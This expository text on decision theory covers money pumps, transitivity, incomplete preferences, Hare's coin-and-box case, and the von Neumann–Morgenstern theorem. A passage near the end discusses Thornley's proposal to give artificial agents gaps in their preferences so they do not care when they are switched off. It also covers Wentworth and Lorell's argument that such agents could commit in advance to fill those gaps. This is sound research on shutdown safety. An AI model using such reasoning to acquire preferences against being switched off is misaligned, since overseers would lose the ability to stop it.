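The third assumption matters for people like Broome's traveller, Maurice. Nobody can offer him the mountains in exchange for a day at home on which he has refused only Rome. Gustafsson avoids this problem by offering him a day at home without cowardice, which Gustafsson thinks Maurice should value as much as the first.

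### Keeping to a plan

Resolute choice conflicts with the second assumption. A resolute applicant plans to refuse all three offers and follows her plan, so she keeps A for free. But at the third offer she has to turn down C, which she prefers to A, and it is not obvious how she can rationally do this.

If she acts against what she prefers, all things considered, Gustafsson counts that as irrational at the moment she does it. If adopting the plan changes her preferences so that she now wants A most, she has escaped the loss only by giving up her cyclic preferences. If the plan makes her unable to accept C, then she could bind herself at the start, an option the original problem did not include. The dean could add this option and make it too expensive to be worth taking.

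She might instead value keeping to her plans, and so prefer A with her plan kept to C with her plan broken. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about this for its own sake, because her reasons for making the plan no longer apply by the third offer. He accepts that this view limits what people may want as well as how their wants should fit together, and a moderate Humean would reject that limit. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz made the weaker claim that rationality does not require resoluteness, because rationality applies to single actions and not to whole courses of action. People may still be resolute if they want to be. So the pump does not seem to work against someone who cares about keeping to her plans, but a person could have cyclic preferences without caring about that.

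### What the loss proves

Few people will ever meet such a dean, so cyclic preferences pose little practical danger. Gustafsson does not argue that they tend to have bad effects. His fourth assumption rests on the idea that a person's rationality should not depend on whom she happens to meet. He treats the loss as a sign of a fault she has whether or not she meets the dean. Rabinowicz had questioned in 2000 whether exploitability shows irrationality, and he and Gustafsson leave the question open.

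Ulysses gives some reason to doubt that an avoidable loss shows preferences to be inconsistent. He too accepts such a loss, by enduring humiliation for a homecoming he could have had without it, but he does so because he expects his preferences to change, and this doesn't make them inconsistent. The applicant loses money because of preferences she holds throughout, so her loss is better evidence that something is wrong with them. It still doesn't prove that she has misjudged the contracts. If a contract's merits really depended on what she compared it with, all three of her comparisons could be right, and she would lose the fee because the merits vary in this way. The money pump shows that cyclic preferences can defeat a person's own purposes, but showing that they are inconsistent evaluations takes a further argument.

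Critics also object that money-pump arguments would show even reasonable preferences to be irrational, such as preferring more money to less. Suppose a trader offers someone more money at every step, without end, but she must give it all back and pay a fee if she accepts every offer. She seems to have reason to accept each offer, yet she would lose money by accepting them all. Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require her to accept every offer, because if it did, she would foresee the loss and refuse the first one. She still has to stop somewhere and miss a larger sum, so he treats paying for nothing as a sign of irrationality but does not treat missing a gain as one.

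Another argument does not require a series of trades. If the applicant could choose from all three contracts at once, she would prefer some other contract to whichever she picked, so she could not settle on any of them. Levy objects in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that this argument assumes her preferences between pairs also determine what she prefers when all three are available. The lenient rule described earlier would let her take any of the three.

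### The comparison with length

Davidson argued that transitivity is part of what "preferred to" means. If length were not transitive, he asked in 1976, "what does it mean to use a number to measure length at all?" If three rods seemed to form a cycle, we would suspect the ruler before we doubted that length is transitive. Davidson thought we should treat preferences the same way, so an observer who seems to have found a cycle should first ask whether he has misunderstood the options. This is good advice, but it doesn't show that nobody has cyclic preferences, because even a charitable interpreter will sometimes find that a person is confused.

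Broome thinks that all comparatives, such as "taller than" and "heavier than", are transitive, and that the transitivity of "better than" is therefore a fact of logic. Applying this to preference requires a further premise, that a rational person prefers an option only if she judges it better. Bradley's view of preference comes close to this premise. Given the premise, a person with cyclic preferences over three options would hold three judgements that cannot all be true. Someone who takes preferences to be dispositions or patterns of choice cannot use this argument and has to rely on something like the money pump.

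The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks we might have to give up the transitivity of "better than", according to a review of his book *Rethinking the Good* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. He argues that different considerations may matter in different comparisons. Someone might compare cars A and B mainly on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty. Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described car doesn't depend on which car it is compared with. If the comparison changes something that matters, he would treat the option as two different options, as with Maurice's day at home.

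But preferences can form a cycle even if each car's merits are fixed, as they did for the buyer who chose whichever car was better on two counts out of three. Transitivity also requires the merits to combine into a single overall amount of goodness. Broome can answer that "wins on more counts" does not mean "better", just as "usually beats" does not mean "is a stronger player than". That seems right about the ordinary meaning of the words, but a person who doubts that there is any overall amount of goodness will not accept the comparison with height.

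### Cups of coffee and boxes of ornaments

A standard counterexample to transitive indifference uses 1,000 cups of coffee. The first has no sugar, the second has one grain, and so on up to 999 grains. A drinker who dislikes sugar cannot taste a difference of one grain, so she is indifferent between each cup and the next. But she prefers the first cup to the last. She has no cycle of strict preference, because she never prefers a cup with more sugar to one with less.

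One can still represent her preferences with numbers by adding a threshold, δ, for the smallest difference she notices:

A ≻ B if and only if u(A) − u(B) > δ

Suppose u falls by 1 with each grain and δ is 100. She is indifferent between no grains and 80, and between 80 and 160, but prefers none to 160. Her strict preferences are transitive, since two differences of more than 100 add up to more than 200. They cannot form a cycle, because that would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. So we can use this method to answer Davidson's question for people whose indifference is not transitive, but not for people whose strict preferences form a cycle.

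A defender of transitive indifference can reply that failing to taste a difference between two cups is not the same as valuing them equally. Gustafsson points out that people can detect such differences indirectly. If a drinker can tell one lump of sugar from three but not two from three, she can distinguish the one-lump cup from the two-lump cup by comparing each with the three-lump cup, and can then rank them if she wants to. But if she cares only about how a cup tastes while she is drinking it, she seems to have little reason to do so.

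Small differences are harder to ignore when an option has several parts. In an example from George Schumm, a buyer chooses between three boxes, each with a red, a green and a blue Christmas ornament. Suppose the ornaments have the values below and she notices only differences greater than 1.

| | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Box 1** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Box 2** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
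| **Box 3** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

She prefers box 1 to box 2 because she prefers its red ornament and is indifferent between the two green ornaments and between the two blue ones. She likewise prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ornament, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. These strict preferences form a cycle, but only because her indifference between ornaments of the same colour is not transitive. For example, she prefers the first red ornament to the second but is indifferent between each of them and the third. If she counted the differences she overlooks, she would rank the boxes equally.

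Gustafsson uses the same arrangement to argue for transitivity. The classic pump does not cover intransitive indifference, and *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) describes Gustafsson's 2010 extension as the most interesting attempt to include it. For example, someone who likes sugar might prefer three lumps to one, but be indifferent between one and two and between two and three. We offer her three gambles on which of three events will happen.

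| | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gamble 1** | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| **Gamble 2** | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| **Gamble 3** | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

The dominance principle requires her to prefer a gamble that is at least as good in every event and better in one. She must then prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, gamble 2 to gamble 3 and gamble 3 to gamble 1, so the dean can use her as a money pump. The events correspond to Schumm's colours. Schumm uses his buyer to argue that sensible people can have cyclic preferences, whereas Gustafsson concludes that indifference ought to be transitive. Gustafsson's conclusion seems better for anyone who accepts dominance. She can avoid both cycles by taking into account differences too small to taste, but she then has to admit that she was not strictly indifferent between the cups.

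### Pain by small steps and pleasure by long ones

Warren Quinn's self-torturer has a device in his body with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may leave it alone or turn it up by one, and he gets $10,000 each time he turns it up. He can never turn it down. Each increase in pain is negligible, so he prefers to take the money every time. Yet he may reach a setting so painful that he would give up his whole fortune to return to 0. Unlike the coffee drinker, he has a cycle of strict preferences.

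One reply is that if setting 1,000 with $10 million is worse for him than setting 0 with nothing, then the thousand increases together harm him more than the money benefits him. At least one increase must therefore have harmed him more than the payment for it benefited him. This assumes that pain and money can be added up on one scale, which Quinn's defenders may deny. But the pain at the end consists only of the increases, so it is hard to believe that none of them made him worse off. He can also compare neighbouring settings indirectly, by comparing each with a much lower one. Resolute choice is most attractive in this case, because he would do better to pick a moderate setting in advance and stop there, even if one more increase looked worthwhile when he arrived.

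Temkin and the philosopher Stuart Rachels discuss sequences in which the considerations change gradually. Option A is a year of extraordinary ecstasy, B is two years of slightly less intense pleasure, and each later option lasts twice as long as the one before and is slightly less intense. The last, Z, is about 33.5 million years of mild pleasure. Each option seems better than the one before it, because the length doubles and the intensity hardly changes. But many people think A is better than Z, because the difference in intensity is enormous. The applicant's preferences had the same structure, since prestige decided the comparisons between neighboring options and pay decided the comparison between the first and last.

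A person can rank A above Z without a cycle if each additional year matters less to her than the one before. Suppose the intensity starts at 100 and falls by 3 at each step, and she values an option at its intensity multiplied by y/(y + 1), where y is the number of years.

| Option | A | B | C | D | E | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Years** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | about 33.5 million |
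| **Value** | 50 | 65 | 75 | 81 | 83 | 82 | 25 |

She accepts the first four steps and rejects all the later ones. She therefore has to turn down an extra 16 million years for the sake of slightly more intense pleasure. Although that sounds odd, intuitions about the late steps are weak evidence against transitivity, because nobody can really imagine the difference between 16 million years and 33 million. Alternatively, she might decide that she cannot rank one of the options in the sequence against the next. A preferential gap would then replace one of the strict preferences that made up the cycle, and she would give up completeness to keep transitivity.

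## Completeness and options that cannot be ranked

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). He thought that the other axioms also misdescribe real people, but that completeness is hard to accept even as a standard for what people should prefer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theorem relies on completeness, also had doubts about it.

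How plausible completeness is depends on what a preference is. If choosing X when Y is available is enough for X ≽ Y, anyone who has to take one of two options ranks them by choosing, and completeness is nearly automatic. If a preference is a judgement, a person may never have made one about the two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers hold that rationality restricts the judgements a person makes but does not require her to judge every pair of options. Completeness is more plausible when the options are alike, as investment portfolios are.

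### The small-improvement argument

Suppose the hiker wins a competition and can choose between a week's skiing in the Alps and a week at the beach. After thinking about it, she prefers neither. A defender of completeness can say that she is indifferent. In 1974 the philosopher Ronald de Sousa argued against this reading by slightly improving one of the options. Let A be the skiing, B the beach, and A⁺ the skiing with $20 in cash.

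1. She prefers A⁺ to A.
2. She does not prefer A⁺ to B, because $20 is too little to decide between two such different holidays.
3. If she were indifferent between A and B, then, since she prefers A⁺ to A, she would also prefer A⁺ to B.

So she is not indifferent between A and B. Since she prefers neither, she has a preferential gap. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, calls this attitude insensitive to mild sweetening. If a large enough gift were added to one option, she would presumably prefer that option.

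The third step is a form of transitivity, and someone can keep completeness by rejecting it. The coffee drinker who cannot taste one grain of sugar is an imperfect precedent. Her indifference is also intransitive, but she overlooks differences between neighbouring cups, whereas the hiker knows exactly what $20 is worth to her. Defining preference as choice doesn't remove the difficulty. If the hiker might take either holiday from {A, B} and either from {A⁺, B}, but always takes A⁺ from {A, A⁺}, this definition counts her as indifferent in the first two cases. Her ranking is then complete, but her indifference is intransitive.

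### Ignorance, vagueness, parity and incomparability

The argument rules out indifference but doesn't settle what is true of the hiker instead. She may have a ranking without knowing what it is. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, claim that everyone, even an irrational person, has complete preferences, at least over things about which they have some preferences. They start from the way comparative words work. If lasagne is extremely tasty and ravioli isn't, it seems to follow that the lasagne is tastier. *The Case for Comparability* (2020), by the same three philosophers, argues that the best explanation of such inferences is a general principle that if two things can be compared in some respect, either one has more of it or they have it equally. They also claim that to prefer X to Y is to like X more than Y, and point out that Irish seems to have no separate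 word for "prefer" and uses a phrase meaning "is better with me". It follows that the hiker likes the skiing more, likes the beach more, or likes them equally, and that she is wrong to infer that she has no preference from the fact that she doesn't know of one.

Risberg and Carlsson (2024) defend incomparability against some of Dorr and colleagues' arguments, which rely on the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. If preferring is liking more, it also follows, surprisingly, that nobody has ever had cyclic preferences, even by mistake, because "more than" is transitive. Dorr and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds complete preferences incredible should deny that preferring is the same as liking more. That seems the right claim to reject, because decision theorists use "prefer" as a technical term, and English grammar cannot settle its properties. Someone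 who takes preferences to be dispositions to choose can easily reject it, although Dorr and colleagues reply that dispositions also come in degrees, so the hiker might be slightly more disposed to choose the beach.

On another explanation, it is vague whether she prefers the skiing, just as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Adding $20 changes the case slightly but leaves it borderline. *The small improvement argument* (2008) says that we cannot use de Sousa's argument to tell this kind of vagueness from true incomparability.

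Broome argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Imagine a series of skiing holidays. The hiker would have to pay $5,000 for the first, and each later one is better by $20, until the last comes with a gift of $5,000. She prefers the beach to the first holiday and prefers the last holiday to the beach. Between them is a zone in which she prefers neither. If the zone consisted of incomparable pairs, its edges would presumably be blurred. Near the upper edge it would be false that the beach is better but unclear whether the skiing is. Broome held that the skiing is then better, since only the skiing has any claim to be. The edge would therefore be sharp, and at some point an extra $20 would be enough to make the skiing better than the beach. He found that hard to believe and concluded that the whole zone is vague.

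*Incommensurability and Vagueness* casts doubt on this argument and describes a model that allows both incomparability and vagueness. Broome's principle does seem questionable, because it does not account for the possibility that, near the upper edge, the two holidays are incomparable rather than the skiing being better.

In *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), the philosopher Ruth Chang argued that nothing of value is incomparable with anything else, but that philosophers were wrong to suppose that better, worse and equal are the only ways two things can compare. She later called the additional relation parity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains one version in terms of all the legitimate estimates of how far A is ahead of B. If they are all positive, A is better, and if they are all zero, A and B are equal. If there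 are no legitimate estimates, A and B are incomparable. If the estimates are mixed, A and B are on a par.

Chang supported parity with an argument about artists. Mozart is clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. The sculptor could improve a little at a time until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang argued that no small improvement could make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. This argument is open to doubt because, as with the steps from unsweetened coffee to undrinkable coffee, changes that each seem too small to matter can matter together.

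Finally, the two holidays may be incomparable. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend a principle that helps explain the pattern. If one thing is better than another along one dimension of value and at least as good along all the others, it is better overall. Skiing with $20 is therefore better than skiing without it. But the principle does not rank skiing with $20 against the beach, because each is better along some dimension.

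### Rankings that could be completed

Richard Jeffrey proposed a requirement weaker than completeness: that preferences be coherently extendible. The hiker's preferences may have gaps, as long as she could fill them without breaking any requirement of rationality. B⁺ is the beach holiday with $20. She prefers A⁺ to A and B⁺ to B, and has no other preferences among the four. She could complete this ranking by putting both skiing holidays above both beach holidays, or the other way round, or by ranking A⁺ equally with B⁺ and A equally with B. She doesn't have to adopt any of these rankings.

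Kotaro Suzumura showed in 1976 that a complete and transitive ranking can keep all of a person's preferences unless some chain of weak preferences, at least one of them strict, leads back to where it started (reported in Gorno and Monteiro, 2021, *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*). The job applicant's cyclic preferences therefore cannot be completed in this way. Neither can the coffee drinker's if she is indifferent between neighbouring cups, because a chain of indifference leads from the sweetest cup to the unsweetened one, which she strictly prefers to the sweetest. If she has preferential gaps between neighbouring cups instead, there is no such chain, and her preferences can be completed.

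Jeffrey's requirement seems reasonable even to someone who rejects completeness. If no way of filling the gaps in a person's preferences would make them consistent, the preferences the person already has must conflict.

### More than one utility function

A single utility function cannot fully represent a gap, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. But Aumann showed in 1962 that, given suitable conditions on preferences between lotteries, some function gives X a higher expected utility than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y, though not only then. For the hiker, such a function might give A and B a utility of 2, and A⁺ and B⁺ a utility of 3. If she always chooses the available option with the highest number, she will never pass over an option she prefers to the one she chooses. But nobody could recover her preferences from the numbers, as Gorno and Monteiro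 point out. A and B have the same utility although she is not indifferent between them.

A set of utility functions preserves the missing information. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that, given standard conditions other than completeness, preferences between lotteries have an exact representation of this kind:

X ≽ Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) on every function in the set

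Two functions are enough for the hiker.

| | A (skiing) | A⁺ (skiing and $20) | B (beach) | B⁺ (beach and $20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **u₁** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **u₂** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both functions rank A⁺ above A and B⁺ above B, so she prefers A⁺ to A and B⁺ to B. A scores higher than B on u₁ but lower on u₂, so she has a gap between them. Adding $20 to the skiing doesn't remove the gap, because A⁺ scores 4 against B's 1 on u₁ but only 2 against B's 3 on u₂. If each further $20 also adds 1 to both scores, she will prefer the skiing once it comes with $40, because it then scores 5 against the beach's 1 on u₁ and ties with it at 3 on u₂.

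Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, obtains a set of functions without using lotteries. He lists the exchanges that an agent regards as no worse than keeping what she has, and includes every function whose value none of these exchanges lowers. If there are finitely many options, the agent weakly prefers one option to another exactly when the first scores at least as high on every function in the set.

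Gaps can also come from uncertain beliefs. Suppose the hiker's utilities are 10 for the view, 5 for the valley walk and 0 for the soaking, but she can only say that the chance of fair weather is between 0.3 and 0.7. The ridge walk's expected utility is then anywhere from 3 to 7. On a model by the economist Truman Bewley, which Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) discuss in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, she weakly prefers one walk only if its expected utility is at least as high on every probability she allows, so here she has a gap. On an opposite model by Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper, she weakly prefers a walk if its expected utility is at least as high on any one of those probabilities. Her preferences are then complete, and she is indifferent between the walks. But she would still be indifferent between the ridge and the valley if a bar of chocolate raised the valley walk to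 5.5, so her indifference is not transitive. Nakamura and Yanagita study rankings between these extremes and find that completeness requires the agent to reach verdicts easily, while a weakened form of transitivity requires her to withhold some of them.

### Choosing without a ranking

A person with gaps in her preferences still has to choose. Aumann suggested that she may take any option as long as she does not prefer another available option to it. In 1974 the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, under which she may take an option only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one function in the set.

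The rules can differ when there are three options. Suppose the hiker can also choose a week's cycling, with a utility of 1.5 on both functions. She prefers neither skiing nor the beach to cycling, because skiing has a utility of only 1 on u₂ and the beach has only 1 on u₁. Aumann's rule therefore allows all three holidays. Levi's rule forbids cycling, because skiing is best on u₁ and the beach is best on u₂. This seems right if she can toss a coin between skiing and the beach, because the toss has an expected utility of 2 on both functions and so she prefers it to cycling.

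If cycling had a utility of 2.5 on both functions, it would be a good compromise and would beat the coin toss. Yet Levi's rule would still forbid it if u₁ and u₂ were the only functions in the set. The rule would permit cycling if the set also included their average, on which cycling has 2.5 and skiing and the beach have 2. Adding the average does not change the hiker's preferences, since whatever ranks higher on both functions also ranks higher on their average. Anyone who uses Levi's rule therefore has to decide which functions belong in the set, even when the preferences are fixed.

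### Two boxes and a coin

Hare devised a case in which two attractive ideas about gaps conflict. Doody describes it with holiday vouchers in *Hard Choices Made Harder*. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the skiing voucher and which the beach voucher, then adds $20 to the left box. The hiker may take one box.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility on u₁ | Expected utility on u₂ |
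|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left box** | A⁺ | B⁺ | (4 + 2)/2 = 3 | (2 + 4)/2 = 3 |
| **Right box** | B | A | (1 + 3)/2 = 2 | (3 + 1)/2 = 2 |

The left box is better on both functions, so the set representation implies that she prefers it, and she must take it under both Aumann's rule and Levi's rule. But if the coin landed heads, she has no preference between A⁺ and B, and if it landed tails, she has none between B⁺ and A. So she knows that, however the coin landed, she does not prefer the contents of the left box to those of the right.

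Hare cautiously favors what he calls prospectism, on which she should take the left box. The alternative, deferentialism, allows her to use a different utility function for each state. If she uses u₂ for heads and u₁ for tails, the right box has an expected utility of 3 and the left box only 2, so she may take either.

Doody shows that someone with gaps cannot satisfy every principle that seems plausible here. Without the $20, the left box gives the same even chance of either holiday as the right box, so the hiker should be indifferent between them. She should prefer the left box with the $20 to the left box without it, because it is better whichever way the coin fell. It follows that she should prefer the left box with the $20 to the right box. Yet it also seems that rationality cannot require her to prefer an option when she knows that she does not prefer its result to the result of the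 other.

Those who side with Hare reject this last principle because any reason the hiker has to take the right box is equally a reason to take the left, and only the left has the $20. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield replies that she cares about getting the better prize, and a theory requiring her to take the left box goes beyond that. Doody adds that people who agree with Schoenfield should not accept that the hiker is indifferent between the unsweetened boxes. Swapping the prizes between heads and tails leaves the chances unchanged, but it changes what the hiker can know about how the actual prizes compare.

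Hare's position seems stronger. Before she learns the result, her reasons for skiing and for the beach support both boxes equally, and the money is the only difference. Once she learns the result, she would be choosing between one holiday and the other, which explains why $20 would no longer be decisive. Comparing the boxes on each dimension of value supports the same answer if we count the chance of each holiday as a dimension, since the left box is then better on money and equal on everything else.

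The answer also depends on why the hiker's preferences have a gap. If she has a ranking she doesn't know, u₁ and u₂ might be her two guesses about it, and the left box is better on both. If her preference is vague, the left box is better on every way of making it precise. Deferentialism is easier to defend if her preferences are truly incomplete, so that the functions don't represent any hidden or precise ranking. Jeffrey's requirement allows this, because a person with no preference between the boxes could still come to prefer the left one.

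### Preferring a gamble to all its prizes

Lederman considers a weaker principle, Negative Dominance, which allows a preference for one lottery over another only if the agent prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Hare's case meets this condition because the hiker prefers A⁺, which the left box could yield, to A, which the right box could yield, although the two never occur on the same result of the coin.

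Even this weaker principle conflicts with representing preferences by sets of functions. The hiker prefers a coin toss between skiing and the beach to a week's cycling at 1.5, but she prefers neither skiing nor the beach to cycling. Lederman's own example is a shopper who likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate for trading one against the other. She prefers gaining one of each to keeping what she has, but she has no preference between keeping what she has and gaining four apples while losing two oranges, or gaining four oranges while losing two apples. An even chance of these two trades gives her one more apple and one more orange on average, so it looks attractive, but she will get the result of only one trade, and she prefers neither result to what she already has.

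Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence if a person's preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes. Independence is the condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery leaves their ranking unchanged. He also shows that a theory can consistently keep Negative Dominance and weaken independence.

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use the same principle to argue that any two outcomes can be compared in value. Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and that a coin toss will determine two people's careers. Under the first policy, the coin decides which of them becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. Under the second, if the coin lands heads, both become artists, with slightly better lives than the artist has under the first policy. If it lands tails, both become bankers. The second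 policy gives each person a better prospect, so it seems better overall. But if the careers are incomparable, no outcome in which both people have the same career is better than one in which their careers differ. By Negative Dominance, the second policy is therefore not better. This conflict disappears if the careers are comparable.

Tarsney and colleagues think that a defender of incomparability would do best to give up Negative Dominance, especially if she explains gaps in preference by vagueness. The cycling example suggests why. The hiker ranks skiing above cycling on u₁ and the beach above cycling on u₂, so however we make her preferences precise, the toss has a prize that she ranks above cycling, though not always the same one. A defender who thinks the gaps are more than vagueness cannot say this, and has more reason to follow Lederman and weaken independence.

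### Trading away the $20

The argument from sure loss also applies to gaps in preferences. Suppose the hiker holds A⁺ and someone offers her B in exchange. She prefers neither, so it seems she may accept. He then offers her A for B, and it seems she may accept that too. If she makes both trades, she ends up with the skiing but not the $20, although she could have kept both.

Unlike the job applicant with cyclic preferences, she doesn't prefer what she gets to what she gives up in either exchange. She could have refused both offers, so the argument has to show that preferences are at fault if they even permit such a loss. In *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument* (2015), Peterson uses a loss of this kind against Hare's view. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) responds with a refined version of the view that is meant to avoid such losses.

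A simpler reply is that the hiker can follow a rule against taking anything worse than an option she has already given up. Once she has given up A⁺, she may keep B but may not exchange it for A. This rule is easier to defend than the resolute plan that would save the applicant, because that plan requires the applicant to turn down a contract she prefers. The hiker has no preference between A and B, so refusing A doesn't go against her preferences. The rule conflicts with Gustafsson's assumption that options already gone are irrelevant to what it is rational to do now. Two people with the same preferences, both holding B, might have to respond differently to the same offer because they gave up different options. But taking past options into account seems a minor drawback if the hiker's only alternative is to lose $20 for nothing.

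Some researchers have argued that the threat of such losses would push advanced artificial agents towards complete preferences and the maximisation of expected utility. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales rejected this argument in 2023, Thornley partly because an agent could follow a rule like the hiker's. Sami Petersen stated such a rule formally in the same year and argued that an agent following it need not end up acting on a complete ranking. Also in 2023, John Wentworth and David Lorell replied to the general idea with a different argument, that an agent with gaps in its preferences would gain by committing in advance to fill them. Using the numbers from Hare's case, suppose an agent will hold B if a coin lands heads and A if it lands tails, and can then exchange B for A⁺ or A for B⁺. If it refuses every exchange that is worse on either function, it keeps what it has and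 gets an expected utility of 2 on both. If it commits before the toss to accepting either exchange, it gets 3 on both. It will then act as if it preferred A⁺ to B and B⁺ to A, and its choices will fit a complete ranking that places A and B level.

The dispute matters to Thornley because he hopes to use gaps to make artificial agents safe to switch off. In 2025 he proposed training them to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that an agent would have no preference between being switched off sooner and being switched off later. He proved that, given some further conditions, such an agent would ignore the probabilities of being switched off at different times when making other choices. Wentworth and Lorell's argument challenges this plan if the agent can make binding commitments and treats its future opportunities as a gamble, as Hare recommends. The argument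 shows that an agent can benefit from filling gaps, but whether training would produce an agent that fills them depends on how the training works.

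## From a ranking to a utility scale

If the hiker has finitely many options and her preferences over them are complete and transitive, it is easy to represent those preferences with numbers. Each option's number is how many options it ranks at least as high as, counting itself. The view, the pleasant walk and the soaking then get 3, 2 and 1. If X ≽ Y, transitivity guarantees that X ranks at least as high as everything Y does, so X's number is at least as large as Y's. If X ≻ Y, X's number is larger, because X counts towards its own number but not towards Y's. The numbers therefore match the ranking exactly. This assignment of numbers is an ordinal utility function, and any other numbers in the same order would represent the ranking equally well.

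The result doesn't extend to every infinite set. A walker might compare walks by safety and scenery, each of which can take any value on a continuous scale. She always prefers the safer walk, however small the difference, and uses scenery only to break ties. Her ranking is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then the next. It is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it.

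To see why, suppose there are two walks at each level of safety, one with a scenery score of 0 and one with a score of 1. She prefers the second, so its utility must be higher, leaving a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different levels of safety can't overlap, because she ranks both walks at the safer level above both walks at the less safe level. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of safety would need a fraction of its own. That is impossible, because a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions.

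### Interval scales

The hiker can't use ordinal utilities to decide which walk to take, because the order of their averages depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Averages are useful on an interval scale, where only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Temperature is measured on such a scale, and we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice as large as a rise from 20 to 25, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 9 degrees. If we likewise multiply every utility by the same positive number and add a constant, the average for every lottery changes in the same way, so the averages stay in the same order.

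### Calibrating the hiker's scale

Ramsey's idea of using uncertain prospects provides a way to construct such a scale. Give the view a utility of 1 and the soaking 0. Then offer the hiker a choice between the valley walk and a lottery that yields the view with some probability and the soaking otherwise. Suppose she takes the walk when the chance of the view is 0.5 and the lottery when it is 0.9. By trying chances in between, we can look for the one that makes her indifferent. If it is 0.7, the walk has a utility of 0.7, because that is the lottery's expected utility:

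0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 0 = 0.7

The valley walk has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where the soaking is 0 and the view is 1. She can now use her ranking of outcomes to choose under risk. If the chance of a storm is 0.2, the ridge has an expected utility of 0.8 and she should take it. At a 0.4 chance, the ridge's expected utility drops to 0.6, which is less than the walk's 0.7, so she should walk in the valley.

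This calculation assumes that she values lotteries at their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced the assumption with conditions on her preferences.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Write pA + (1 − p)B for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may be outcomes or further lotteries. The theorem concerns preferences over all the lotteries that one can build from a finite set of outcomes. In a common modern version, the conditions are:

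- **Completeness and transitivity**, which now apply to lotteries as well as outcomes.
- **Continuity:** if A ≻ B ≻ C, there is a probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, such that B ~ pA + (1 − p)C.
- **Independence:** for any lottery C and any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.
- **Reduction of compound lotteries:** if two lotteries give every outcome the same overall probability, the agent is indifferent between them.

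Stefánsson says in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that people often forget the last condition. It implies, for example, that a chance to win a prize by tossing three heads in a row is worth the same as a chance to win it by drawing the one yellow ball among eight. This seems reasonable, but it excludes anyone who enjoys the suspense of several tosses.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that, for any lotteries L and M,

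L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M)

One half of the proof is short. If someone maximises expected utility, mixing A and B with the same C adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison, so independence holds. The other conditions are easy to check. The other half uses the same method as the hiker's calibration. If she is indifferent between all outcomes, we can give them all the same number. Otherwise, let T be an outcome she ranks highest and W one she ranks lowest.

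1. **She prefers a greater chance of T.** A 0.8 chance of the view and a 0.6 chance of the view have a 0.6 chance of the view and a 0.2 chance of the soaking in common. They differ only in the remaining 0.2, which goes to the view in one and the soaking in the other. Since she prefers the view to the soaking, independence requires her to prefer the 0.8 chance.
2. **Match each outcome to a lottery.** By continuity, there is a chance of T, with W otherwise, that she ranks level with a given outcome X. By the previous step there is only one such chance. Call it u(X), and let u(T) be 1 and u(W) be 0.
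3. **Substitute.** Take any lottery and replace each of its prizes with the matching lottery over T and W. By independence, she is indifferent to each replacement, and by transitivity she ranks the final lottery level with the original.
4. **Reduce.** Every prize is now T or W. If the original lottery gave X₁ a probability of p₁, X₂ a probability of p₂ and so on, the overall chance of T is p₁ · u(X₁) + p₂ · u(X₂) + … , which is the original lottery's expected utility.

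She is indifferent between each lottery and a chance of T equal to the lottery's expected utility. Since she prefers greater chances of T, she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose a lottery gives the hiker a 1/2 chance of the valley walk, a 1/4 chance of the view and a 1/4 chance of the soaking. She is indifferent between the walk and a 0.7 chance of the view, so we can replace one with the other, which brings the total chance of the view to 0.25 + (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.6. She should therefore prefer a certain walk to this lottery, because the walk is equivalent to a 0.7 chance of the view.

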